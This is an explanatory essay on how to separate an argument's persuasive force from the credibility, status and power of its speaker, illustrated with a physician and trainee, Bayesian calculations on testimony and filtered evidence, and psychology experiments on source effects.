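# Separating an argument's persuasive force from its speaker's, especially under unequal power

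## What does it mean to separate an argument from its speaker?

Separating an argument from its speaker means working out how much of a listener's agreement comes from the reasons and how much comes from the person who gave them. An argument is a set of premises in support of a conclusion, whoever offers them. The speaker is whoever presents it, in speech or in writing, and may be a person, an institution or an AI system. Students of rhetoric have discussed the problem since antiquity, and philosophers, probability theorists and experimental psychologists have since studied it too. It matters in practice because people rarely meet an argument without a speaker, and the speaker is often their doctor or employer.

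Suppose a chief physician, who writes a trainee's year-end evaluation, tells him that they should change a patient's drug. She explains that the kidneys clear the current drug from the blood, and this patient's kidney function has fallen over the past week, so the drug is probably building up towards a harmful level. A second drug, which the liver clears, treats the same condition equally well. The trainee thinks for a moment and agrees.

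He may have agreed because of the reasons alone, in which case he would have agreed just as readily if he had read the same sentences on an unsigned sheet of paper. He may have stopped following the argument at the word "clear" and agreed because she is usually right. Or he may have had a doubt about the second drug and kept it to himself. An observer would see the same nod in each case. The nod is assent, meaning outward agreement, which may or may not express a belief.

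Even where the trainee does come to believe her, persuasive force is different from evidential strength. Persuasive force is how far something changes a listener's belief, and evidential strength is how far it should. An experimenter can measure persuasive force by asking people what they think before and after, but has to assess evidential strength by reasoning about what bears on the truth of the claim. Either can exceed the other, since a weak argument from the chief may convince the whole ward while a sound objection from a night nurse convinces no one.

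### Credibility, status and power

Besides her reasons, the chief has credibility, status and power. Credibility is how competent and honest a listener believes a speaker to be on the subject, and the listener can be wrong. Status is the esteem or rank a speaker enjoys, whether or not it reflects competence. Power is the ability to reward, punish or otherwise affect the listener.

On an ordinary ward, the same person tends to have all of these, so they are easy to confuse, but a person can have one without the others. The ward pharmacist may know more than the chief about how the body clears drugs, but has lower rank and no say over the trainee's career. A retired professor keeps her status after losing her power and perhaps her knowledge of current drugs. The hospital's finance director knows nothing about kidneys but can abolish the trainee's post.

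In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle attributes a speech's persuasive force to the speaker's character, the hearers' emotions and the proof, or apparent proof, in the words themselves. He considered character very persuasive, especially where certainty is out of reach, but he wanted it to show in what the speaker says rather than rest on prior reputation. He thought confidence in a speaker depends on good sense, good moral character and goodwill. Competence and honesty cover the first two. Honesty covers goodwill only if it includes candour, because a speaker without goodwill may say nothing false and still keep quiet about the best course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) reads him as holding that only the argument is probative, because it alone connects the conclusion to evident facts or to the audience's existing beliefs.

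### Three ways a speaker can move a listener

The most respectable way for a speaker's identity to add to an argument's force is as evidence that the premises are true. The trainee cannot check at the bedside whether the second drug works equally well. But the chief has prescribed both drugs for twenty years and has no motive to mislead him, so the claim is more likely to be true because she makes it.

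A speaker can also affect how closely and charitably a listener interprets an argument. When the chief talks, the trainee listens to the end, fills in the steps she skips, and takes a loose phrase in its best sense. Her "equally well" could refer to most patients or to patients with failing kidneys, and only the latter helps here. He would have asked a fellow trainee which was meant. Dislike has the opposite effect, since a listener who distrusts the speaker looks for gaps and may find one that any argument of that length would contain.

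Disagreeing may also bring the trainee an unpleasant morning, a reputation for being difficult, or a worse evaluation. Even without a threat, he may feel that contradicting her would be presumptuous, a pressure that John Locke described in the seventeenth century in his account of appeals to respect. The obvious effect is that he says yes while privately thinking no. But the pressure can also change what he believes, because someone who would suffer for expressing a doubt has a motive to stop entertaining it.

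All of these can operate at once on the same sentence. One can also lead to another, as when fear of the chief makes the trainee interpret her words charitably.

### What the premises take on trust

Even if the trainee on the ward ignores who is making the argument, he still has to trust other speakers for its premises. He read in a reference book that the kidneys clear the first drug, and he believes it because he trusts the people who compiled the book. The kidney result comes from a laboratory he has never visited. The claim that the second drug works equally well rests on trials that he did not run and that the chief may know only from a summary. The only part he can check by reasoning alone is the step from poor clearance to accumulation.

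Philosophers call a speaker's assertion testimony when a listener takes it as a reason to believe what was asserted. Nearly every argument about the world contains testimony, because its premises are facts that somebody else observed. Accepting testimony is different from deference, which is believing something because a speaker believes it, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. A trainee who follows the chief's reasoning and takes one premise on her word has accepted testimony within an argument, but he would have deferred if he had stopped listening and adopted her conclusion.

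The chief also testifies, less visibly, through what she leaves out. Her argument is not a proof, and a further fact could overturn it. For example, the second drug might react badly with something else the patient takes. By presenting her premises as enough to act on, she implicitly vouches that she knows of no such fact, and the trainee relies on that assurance. A short arithmetic proof requires almost no trust in the speaker, because everything it needs is on the page. Medical, political and historical arguments do require trust, and if the speaker's name is hidden, the reader still needs that trust but has to guess how much is appropriate.

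### What an assertion is worth

Probability theory gives a way of saying how much the chief's word should count. It is convenient to work in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the second drug works equally well, and the observation is that the chief says it does.

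Suppose the trainee starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. He thinks she would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true, since she might not bring it up, and with probability 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so his new odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent. A fellow trainee who half remembers a lecture might make the same assertion with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. That ratio is 1.5, which raises the listener's probability only from 50 to 60 per cent.

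The figures are invented, but they show where credibility enters the ratio. The 0.1 has to cover cases in which the chief is honestly mistaken and cases in which she says what she does not believe. Doubt about either her competence or her honesty therefore raises the denominator and lowers the ratio.

Likelihood ratios also measure the gap between persuasive force and evidential strength. If the trainee ends up 98 per cent sure, his odds have risen from even to 49 to 1, as if her word had a likelihood ratio of 49. By his own estimates the ratio was 8, so something other than the evidence raised his odds by a further factor of about six.

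Her power over him is one candidate. She is equally likely to be writing his evaluation whether or not the second drug works, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay where they were. Fear of a bad evaluation may be a good reason to say yes, but it isn't evidence about whether the drug works, as he could confirm by imagining that another doctor took over his evaluation tomorrow. Her rank, and the power that goes with it, may also be evidence of her competence, since hospitals may promote good doctors. In that case, she is again moving him through evidence about the premises.

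Close attention often improves judgement, so if he listens harder to the chief and notices a good reason as a result, he is right to be moved by it. He would have found the same reason by reading a note from the pharmacist just as closely, and his attentiveness is not evidence about the drug. The harm comes when he reads only one speaker charitably, because he then credits the chief's argument with strength that he would have missed or denied in the same words from someone else.

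So only treating the speaker as evidence gives the trainee a reason to believe her. The other influences can leave him with a true belief, but by luck or through reasons he could have had without her.

### Why looking inward does not settle it

The trainee's natural next step is to ask himself which influence it was, and he will probably answer that it was the kidney result.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people explained their own judgements, and concluded that such explanations mostly do not come from observing the mental process. People instead report what their general theories suggest would plausibly cause such a judgement, so they are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the trainee would sincerely cite the falling kidney result even if he had been swayed by the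 fact that she writes his evaluation, because only the kidney result seems a respectable cause for a medical opinion.

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave strongly liberal and strongly conservative students an invented news report about either a generous or a harsh welfare proposal, and varied which party backed it. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the proposal 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it higher when Republicans supported it, and the content of the proposal had no direct effect in either group. Yet when Cohen asked what had contributed to their view, the students rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25.

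The study analysed only 72 students, and the report quoted different remarks from politicians in the two conditions, which therefore differed slightly in argument as well as in party label. Bullock (2007) used representative national samples and found that party cues often had much smaller effects than policy information. Even so, the partisans Bullock studied tended to think such cues swayed them much less than they swayed the other side.

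One of Cohen's later experiments suggests why the self-reports go wrong. The party's position changed both the facts people assumed about the proposal and the moral meaning they saw in it. Someone in that condition who says "I was persuaded by the details" is describing his experience accurately, but the party helped shape how he saw those details. The charitable reading of the chief works the same way. This kind of influence is the hardest to detect by introspection, because it feels like being persuaded by the argument. It does not always occur. A large survey experiment, *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, found that people treated the leader's position and the opposing argument as independent pieces of information.

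*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) also seriously challenges the pessimism about self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had counted. The reported weights closely tracked the weights inferred from their choices, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all the same choices, which suggests that they were not merely guessing from their own behaviour. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 studies, finds that people are rarely wholly unaware of how they reach judgements, but that their understanding can be inaccurate or incomplete.

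The trainee, then, knows something about his own mind, but he is in a worse position than the home-hunters. They had a list of attributes in front of them and saw these vary independently a hundred times. He heard one argument once, from one person, and wants to know whether he would have agreed if the pharmacist had made it. Even perfect awareness of the conversation he had would not fully tell him how he would have responded in one that never took place.

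He also can't easily reconstruct how far he moved. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) had people read a text for or against their existing view and then recall what they had believed beforehand. Their recollections shifted towards their current beliefs. A trainee whom the chief has just won over may sincerely remember having half thought so all along, so it seems to him that there is no influence to explain.

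Thinking harder may not help much either. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, report two large experiments in which information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. If the same is true on the ward, the trainee would do better to look up the trials of the second drug than to keep examining his motives.

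## If you understand an argument fully, does it still matter who made it?

Suppose the trainee on the ward reads the trials of the second drug, confirms the kidney result with the laboratory, and works through the chief's reasoning until he could explain it to someone else. The chief's twenty years of experience made her claim more likely to be true when he had only her word for it. Should that experience still count now that he understands her reasons?

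In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued that who made an argument should matter very little once you understand it fully. One fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to a question. "Authority" here means trusted expertise, so his claim is about the speaker's credibility, not the speaker's power over the listener.

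### The geologist and the delinquent

Yudkowsky imagines a listener called Arthur, who hears two equally surprising statements about rocks, both made without reasons. Arthur thinks the one from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90 per cent likely to be true. He gives 10 per cent to the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references, and Arthur gives it 90 per cent. Ernie's explanation depends on several leaps of faith, and Arthur gives his statement 10 per cent. David and Ernie both say that they could not give a better explanation to anyone.

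A good speaker and a good argument have seemed equally valuable so far, but the speaker matters much less once Arthur knows the arguments. When he asks Barry and Charles for their full technical cases, finds them equally good, and checks the references, Barry keeps a minor advantage at best. But when Arthur asks David and Ernie for their credentials and finds those equal too, David, who has the better argument, stays just as far ahead.

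### Screening off in probability theory

Yudkowsky uses the example of a garden sprinkler to show that ordinary probability theory handles both authority and argument, so we don't need to treat them as different kinds of evidence with different rules. The sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should therefore think it 90 per cent likely that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should say 9 per cent, because the sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night.

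Someone who knows both that it is night and that the sprinkler is on should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 90 per cent. The two percentages alone don't settle this, because the answer depends on how the facts are connected. Night makes a slippery pavement more likely only by making it more likely that the sprinkler is on, and this person already knows that it is on.

An expert's opinion occupies the same position as night, on Yudkowsky's account. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who encounter those arguments tend to believe the claim. A listener who knows only what the expert believes can reason back along this chain, from the belief to the probable existence of good arguments, and from there to the probable truth of the claim. But a listener who has the arguments already holds the middle link, so the expert's belief has nothing further to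 reveal. In symbols:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the claim is true given both the argument and the expert's belief, and the right side is its probability given the argument alone.

To illustrate the equation with invented figures, suppose the evidence for a claim has a 0.8 probability of being good if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An expert who examines the evidence has a 0.9 probability of believing the claim if the evidence is good and 0.1 if it is poor. The expert will then believe a true claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a false one with probability 0.26. A listener who starts at even odds and learns only that the expert believes the claim should therefore assign the claim a probability of 0.74.

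A listener who personally examines the evidence and finds it good should move to 80 per cent confidence in the claim. Hearing afterwards that the expert agrees should not change that figure, because an expert who sees good evidence is just as likely to be convinced whether the claim is true or false. A listener who treated the expert's belief as separate evidence would multiply the two likelihood ratios and reach 92 per cent, counting the same evidence twice.

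It makes little difference whether the listener hears the expert or examines the evidence first. A listener who is 74 per cent confident on the expert's word and then finds the evidence poor should drop to 20 per cent, even if the expert still believes the claim. This large drop rests on one listener's reading of the evidence, so it is justified only if that reading is correct and the listener has seen everything the expert saw.

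### Has the listener really got the whole argument?

Yudkowsky states both conditions. Arthur must know enough to assess every step, since otherwise the technical arguments are "just impressive noises". The argument must also contain everything that persuaded the speaker, including any authorities they relied on. So Ernie has to say that he has given the best explanation he can, and if he has, it makes no difference whether he is a physicist or a clown.

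People can easily think they meet the first condition when they don't. The trainee may understand every sentence in the drug trials but not notice that they excluded patients with failing kidneys. One commenter, writing seventeen years after *Argument Screens Off Authority*, argued that popular cranks succeed with audiences who wrongly think they know enough to judge, and that a single flaw can ruin an argument that otherwise looks sound. Yudkowsky himself named global warming as a subject on which people who tried to check the evidence themselves would do even worse than people who tried to decide whom to trust.

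Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a speaker considered doesn't make up for counterevidence the speaker didn't know about. Judging the strength of a step may also take an intuition that comes only with thirty years of practice. So he would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the identical statement from himself. He thinks a stronger argument easily outweighs this advantage, though, and mentions that he has made a minor correction to one of Jaynes's books.

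The economist Robin Hanson replied that people hardly ever present a full case to an audience able to follow it. He said they could do so only in a few technical areas, and seldom bother even there. The arguments they do present, he said, are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

The middle link in Yudkowsky's chain is whatever convinced the chief, but the trainee has only what she said in a minute at the bedside. If she also remembers forty patients who did well on the second drug, her confidence is still evidence after he has checked everything she said. Yudkowsky accepted this point but answered that people still tend to give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate the arguments, and he mentioned herd behaviour among experts and undetected errors in mathematics. So he thought it wiser, as a general habit, to rely more on argument.

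Hanson's objection means the equation holds only for complete arguments, and most arguments are incomplete. Yudkowsky's advice about habits rests instead on a claim about which mistake people usually make, and neither man offered data on that. The commenter who worried about cranks thought a large part of the public now makes the opposite mistake.

### When the speaker chooses what to show

The chief's forty patients are a reason in her favour that she left out. Speakers also leave out reasons against their claims, and they do so more often if they have something to sell. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky considers a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may not lie, but he need not tell everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are in fact more likely to have. If there are enough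 signs to choose from, he can lead a listener who takes each one at face value to any conclusion he likes. *Filtered evidence*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

Yudkowsky recommends asking how likely the speaker was to say this sentence, given how the speaker chooses what to say. He imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how that person chose which flips to report.

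A listener can fully understand a true report of three heads and still need to know how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed, each head doubles the odds, so the listener should go from even odds to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If the speaker's rule was to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and each tail halves the odds, so the listener should end up at 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent.

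The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door, the contestant should switch to door 3, which now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize. If the host would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay with door 1.

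### Ten studies, three of them on the table

A variation on the example shows how much selection can matter when every premise is true. The speaker is now a sales representative for the company that makes the second drug, instead of the chief. Ten studies have tested the claim that this drug works as well as the first. Each comes out favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. The representative knows all ten results and shows the trainee three favourable ones whenever there are at least three. The trainee reads all three and finds nothing wrong with them.

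Taken at face value, each study has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Together, three studies give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which raises a probability from 50 to 77 per cent.

But the trainee should ask how probable it was that the representative would have three favourable studies to show. If the claim is true, the probability that at least three out of ten come out favourable is 0.988. If it is false, the probability is still 0.833, because even an inferior drug will usually do well in a few studies out of ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.988 / 0.833 = 1.19, so the trainee should raise their confidence in the claim from 50 to 54 per cent.

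If a colleague had picked three of the ten studies at random and handed over the same three favourable papers, 3.4 would have been the right figure. So the speaker's identity still matters to a listener who has verified every premise, because it is evidence about the studies the listener hasn't seen. Hanson made a related point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, writing that people really want to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and others typically apply to the evidence they pass on.

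The representative's presentation is still weak evidence for the claim. dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that an argument for a conclusion fixed in advance tells the listener something, because even a clever arguer can't make a convincing case for many false claims. A successful argument is stronger evidence when the listener is harder to convince. If the trainee required at least seven favourable studies, the representative could satisfy him with probability 0.38 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of about 7.

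If a representative can't find even three favourable studies, that is also evidence, and the trainee should lower their estimate from 50 per cent to about 7. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he wrote in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that people can't really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes.

### What silence means

So far the representative has always stopped at three studies. Suppose instead that he presents his favourable studies one at a time until he has none left. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's belief should then rise with each point, because each shows that the arguer had not yet run out, and drop suddenly when he says "Therefore" and stops. Another commenter added, and Yudkowsky agreed, that a series of weak opening points can lower belief even before the end, since people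 usually lead with their best material.

The ten studies make it possible to put figures on this. The trainee starts at 50 per cent in every case.

| Favourable studies shown | Taken at face value | Representative still talking | Representative has finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 54% | 16% |
| 5 | 88% | 69% | 50% |
| 7 | 94% | 87% | 84% |
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Once the representative has finished after showing three studies, the trainee can infer that the other seven were unfavourable, and three good results out of ten count against the drug. When the trainee has seen all ten, every column agrees. Yudkowsky's equation holds exactly in that row because nothing remains hidden, so it no longer matters whether a representative or a colleague with nothing to sell showed the studies.

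The economist Paul Milgrom published a model of this kind of persuasion in 1981. A seller knows the quality of a product and may withhold facts about it but can't misstate them. A sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller withholds. In the example of the ten studies, a seller with ten favourable results will show all ten. A seller with nine will show nine, because a buyer who saw only eight would assume that only eight were favourable. The same reasoning applies to every lower number, so the seller gains nothing by being selective, and the buyer learns as much as if the seller had been candid.

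For this to work, the trainee would have to know that there were ten studies and that the representative had all the results, and the representative would have to lose nothing by talking longer. If the representative had only a minute in the corridor, the trainee can infer much less from the representative's stopping at three, and 54 per cent is again a better estimate than 16. Often the trainee won't know how many studies exist, and then he can't do either calculation properly.

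He can also look for someone with the opposite interest. If a rival company's representative shows him every unfavourable study, he will have seen all ten. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on a similar theory, that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person. He thinks hearing from two biased people works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when there are exactly two possibilities, but much less well for problems with many sides.

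Someone has selected nearly every argument we hear, so suspicion of selected arguments can become an easy excuse for ignoring unwelcome ones. Yudkowsky warns against this. Someone annoyed by a contrary argument probably already knows the subject, including the best points on their own side. They have no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding more points for that side, and should give the uncomfortable fact its full weight. The suspicion is appropriate for someone hearing about a question for the first time and from one side only.

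When a speaker chooses which arguments to present, weak ones can rationally move a listener away from the speaker's conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a note on the essayist Gwern's website, treats each argument as a data point from which the listener estimates an average. Normally a point below the current estimate lowers it. But if the listener knows that the speaker has held some points back, a low point can raise the estimate, because it suggests that the speaker had nothing lower to show. The note offers this as a possible explanation of the backfire effect, in which people who hear arguments against a belief come to hold it more strongly, and which need not be irrational on this account.

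### Can a poor record count against a sound criticism?

In 2025, LessWrong users argued about whether a critic's bad record should count against their criticism. Some objected to commenters who constantly criticised other people's posts but rarely wrote their own, comparing them to a coach who doesn't play the sport. Others argued that a critical comment is valuable if it alerts readers to a real error, which exists no matter who points it out.

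Mathematics provides the clearest case. Suppose a post defines the size of a function as the largest absolute value it reaches, and claims that every continuous function on the real line has a finite size. A commenter answers with f(x) = x, which is continuous and grows without limit. Any reader who understands this example knows the claim is false, whatever the commenter's degrees or previous posts. The commenter also can't mislead the reader by leaving facts out, because no further fact could make the claim true.

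Few criticisms are so easy to check. Suppose a reader accepts 95 per cent of sound criticisms and mistakenly accepts 5 per cent of unsound ones, so a sound criticism is 19 times as likely to be accepted as an unsound one. If a critic has been right six times in ten, a new criticism of theirs that the reader accepts is 97 per cent likely to be sound. For a critic who has been right only one time in ten, the figure is 68 per cent. If the reader mistakenly accepted only one unsound criticism in a thousand, the figure would be above 99 per cent for both critics. A critic's poor record can therefore give readers a reason to doubt a sound criticism, but that reason weakens as they get better at judging the criticism itself.

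The critic's past critiques are the record that counts in this calculation. Whether the critic also writes posts is at most a rough substitute, as one participant noticed when he asked why people couldn't judge critics by their other critiques.

Defenders of the objection had a better argument, based on readers' limited time. Criticism is usually easier to produce than the thing it criticises, much of it is wrong, and outside technical subjects it often takes a long exchange to find out what the critic means. Evidence that the critic has done good work helps a reader decide whether to begin that exchange. Busy authors may reasonably ignore a stranger on these grounds, but they may not conclude that the stranger is wrong.

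The dispute went further when LessWrong's chief moderator, Oliver Habryka, banned Said Achmiz, one of the site's most persistent critics. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, an essay by a friend of Achmiz, objects that the complaints against critical commenters say that their comments are discouraging to receive, but never that they are mistaken. In one example, a post about yeast claimed that its explanation enabled readers to make hard cider from apples, and Achmiz pointed to cider-making instructions that said naive methods give poor results. According to the essay, Habryka cited this exchange as part of a bad pattern without addressing whether Achmiz was right.

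Habryka was concerned about how such comments affected the site, and a moderator may have good reason to care whether discouraged authors stop writing. But that concern is irrelevant to the question about the cider, which a reader can settle by checking the instructions. A friend chose the essay's examples, so they are better evidence about those exchanges than about Achmiz's usual comments.

A critic's habits do matter when readers use true criticisms to judge a whole work. Suppose a critic reports every fault in a post and none of its merits. Each criticism may be correct, but a reader who concludes from ten of them that the post is bad makes the same mistake as the trainee with the three studies, because this critic could have found ten faults in a good post too.

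## How should a listener who cannot check everything use the speaker's credibility?

The trainee could read all ten studies of the second drug if he had a free afternoon. On most days he has only a minute in a corridor while somebody tells him what the studies found, and he has to decide how much to believe a person he only partly trusts.

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of reports from speakers who may be unreliable. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, used the same idea to explain how strong an argument is when the listener doubts its source. In the model, a reliable speaker reports the evidence correctly, while an unreliable speaker's report is unrelated to the truth, as if the speaker had flipped a coin. The listener can't tell which kind of speaker this is, so the model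 treats credibility as the probability the listener assigns to the speaker being reliable.

### The most a doubtful speaker can prove

Let H be the claim that the second drug works as well as the first. If H is true, the probability that the trainee hears the report is

P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

This is an average over the two kinds of speaker, weighted by how likely each is. The same formula with "not H" in place of H gives the probability of the report if the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio.

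Suppose the trainee starts at 50 per cent, and a sales representative describes a trial so large and well run that its result would settle the question. A reliable speaker would give this report whenever H is true and never when it is false. An unreliable speaker would give it half the time in either case. If the trainee thinks the representative is 60 per cent likely to be reliable, then

P(report | H) = 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

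P(report | not H) = 0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The likelihood ratio is 4, so the trainee should be 80 per cent confident. A better argument wouldn't make him more confident, because the trial is already conclusive as described. His remaining doubt comes entirely from the 40 per cent chance that the description is worthless. If the speaker were 90 per cent likely to be reliable, the two probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.05, and he could be at most 95 per cent confident.

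Most reports describe weaker evidence than this. The table shows how confident the trainee should be after hearing reports of evidence of different strengths, if he starts at 50 per cent. The first column gives the likelihood ratio the evidence would have if he could be sure the speaker was reporting it correctly.

| Strength of the reported evidence | Speaker certainly reliable | 90% likely to be reliable | 60% likely to be reliable |
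|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 65% | 60% |
| 9 | 90% | 86% | 74% |
| 99 | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Conclusive | 100% | 95% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, evidence with a ratio of 9 already brings the trainee within six points of the limit, so the representative would gain little by finding a better trial and more by becoming easier to trust.

The table also shows why credibility and content multiply. Evidence with a ratio of 9 would move the trainee 40 points, from 50 to 90 per cent, if it came from a certainly reliable speaker. The same evidence from a speaker who is 60 per cent likely to be reliable would move him 0.6 × 40 = 24 points, to 74 per cent. If credibility were a fixed bonus, a trusted speaker would add as much support to a worthless argument as to a good one. The shift in points is exactly proportional to reliability only with even starting odds and the symmetrical figures used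 here, but the formula always multiplies the strength of the evidence by the probability that the speaker is reliable.

The limit on the trainee's confidence depends on how likely an unreliable speaker would be to give the same report. If an unreliable representative would praise the drug every time, whether or not the praise was true, even a conclusive trial could raise the trainee's confidence only to 71 per cent. If an unreliable speaker had only a one in ten chance of giving this particular report, the limit would be 94 per cent. Detailed reports that nobody would produce by guesswork or habit can therefore justify more confidence than vague praise from the same person.

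The limit also applies only to what the trainee takes on the representative's word, so he can avoid it by reading the trial himself. He could also ask a second speaker. If that speaker is 60 per cent likely to be reliable and reaches the same conclusion independently, their agreement contributes another ratio of 4, raising the trainee's confidence from 80 to 94 per cent.

### Do people weigh content and source together?

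Hahn and colleagues tested whether people's judgements show this kind of interaction. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read four short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another. In one, Dave says a new drug is safe because he has read that one experiment (or, in another version, fifty) found no side effects. He names either the journal *Science* or a circular email as his source. The other dialogues concerned a genetically modified crop, the release date of a games console, and whether a shop had a certain dress. Each student saw all four combinations of strong or weak evidence and good or bad source, each on a different topic, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be.

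Students gave higher ratings when there was more evidence and when the source was better. Strong evidence from a good source also scored higher than the sum of the two effects would predict. This interaction was statistically significant, though much smaller than either separate effect.

The second experiment measured how much people changed their own minds. Hahn and colleagues asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates whether an invented energy drink called FIZZ would give them more energy, showed them a message about it, and asked again. The message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email. The strong version cited laboratory tests in which an ingredient improved athletes' speed and endurance. A weaker version quoted a football team and a tennis player, and a very weak version praised the bubbles.

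The watchdog was significantly more persuasive than the other source only with the weaker message, which cited sporting endorsements. The two sources had much the same effect with the laboratory tests, and neither had a significant advantage with the bubbles. Average belief after the strong message from the watchdog reached only 7.6 on the 11-point scale, which Hahn and colleagues took as possible evidence of the limit on how far a partly trusted source can raise belief. They acknowledged that people also tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

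Both experiments are evidence against the idea that people simply add a bonus for a good source, but they are weaker evidence for this particular model. The second experiment had only 20 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In the table above, the gap between a good source and a doubtful one widens as the evidence gets stronger, whereas for FIZZ it seemed to close. Hahn and colleagues reply that strengthening an argument moves people less when they are already close to certain. The students may also have found an email more credible when it contained precise test results. A thorough argument tends to make a newcomer look more expert, and the basic model leaves this out if the listener fixes the speaker's credibility in advance.

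### What a surprising claim does to trust

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the listener uses Bayes' rule to update both belief in the claim and trust in the speaker after a single report. Suppose a speaker who is 60 per cent likely to be reliable asserts something that the listener thinks only 10 per cent likely. A reliable speaker would assert it only if it were true, so the chance of hearing it from one was 10 per cent. An unreliable speaker had a 50 per cent chance of asserting it, whether or not it were true. The assertion is therefore more typical of an unreliable speaker, and trust should fall from 60 to 23 per cent. Belief in the claim should still rise, from 10 to 31 per cent.

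If other speakers then independently assert the same thing, the claim becomes more believable, and so does the person who made it first.

| Speakers who have asserted the claim | Belief in the claim | Trust in the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% |
| One | 31% | 23% |
| Two | 64% | 48% |
| Three | 88% | 66% |

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people adjust their trust in this way. In one experiment, 131 people rated how reliable a speaker was, read a claim by that speaker, and rated the speaker again. For instance, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict might claim that drinking plenty of fluids, or taking valium, is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. On a scale from 0 to 10, expected claims raised trust by about 0.45 points and surprising ones lowered it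 by about 1.1.

When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, expected claims again raised trust by about half a point. Surprising claims lowered it by only 0.2, and the data were compatible with no effect. In a further experiment, which never mentioned reliability, participants read that someone had made an expected or a surprising claim, then rated a second, unrelated claim by the same person. They found the second claim more convincing when the first had been expected. This supports the idea that a claim's content affects trust in the speaker, but how much a surprising claim lowers that trust remains uncertain.

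The experiments also suggest that some people treat an unreliable speaker as more often wrong than right. When a drug addict or an oven salesman on commission made a claim, participants' belief in it fell on average, though under the model it should not have changed. A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson and his colleague Staffan Angere allows for this. Many of the unreliable speakers in the study had an obvious motive or weakness connected with the claim, so participants may have been reacting to bias rather than ignorance.

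Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, looked at several speakers in turn. They told 100 people that an economist was completely certain the British stock market would crash within six months, an event participants thought about 32 per cent likely. Trust in the economist fell, but belief in the crash rose. When two more economists agreed, trust in the first recovered. Participants then learned that all three had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. Belief in the crash fell, and it fell further if the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching. Belief moved in the right direction, because three economists who share the same bad training provide less evidence than three independent ones.

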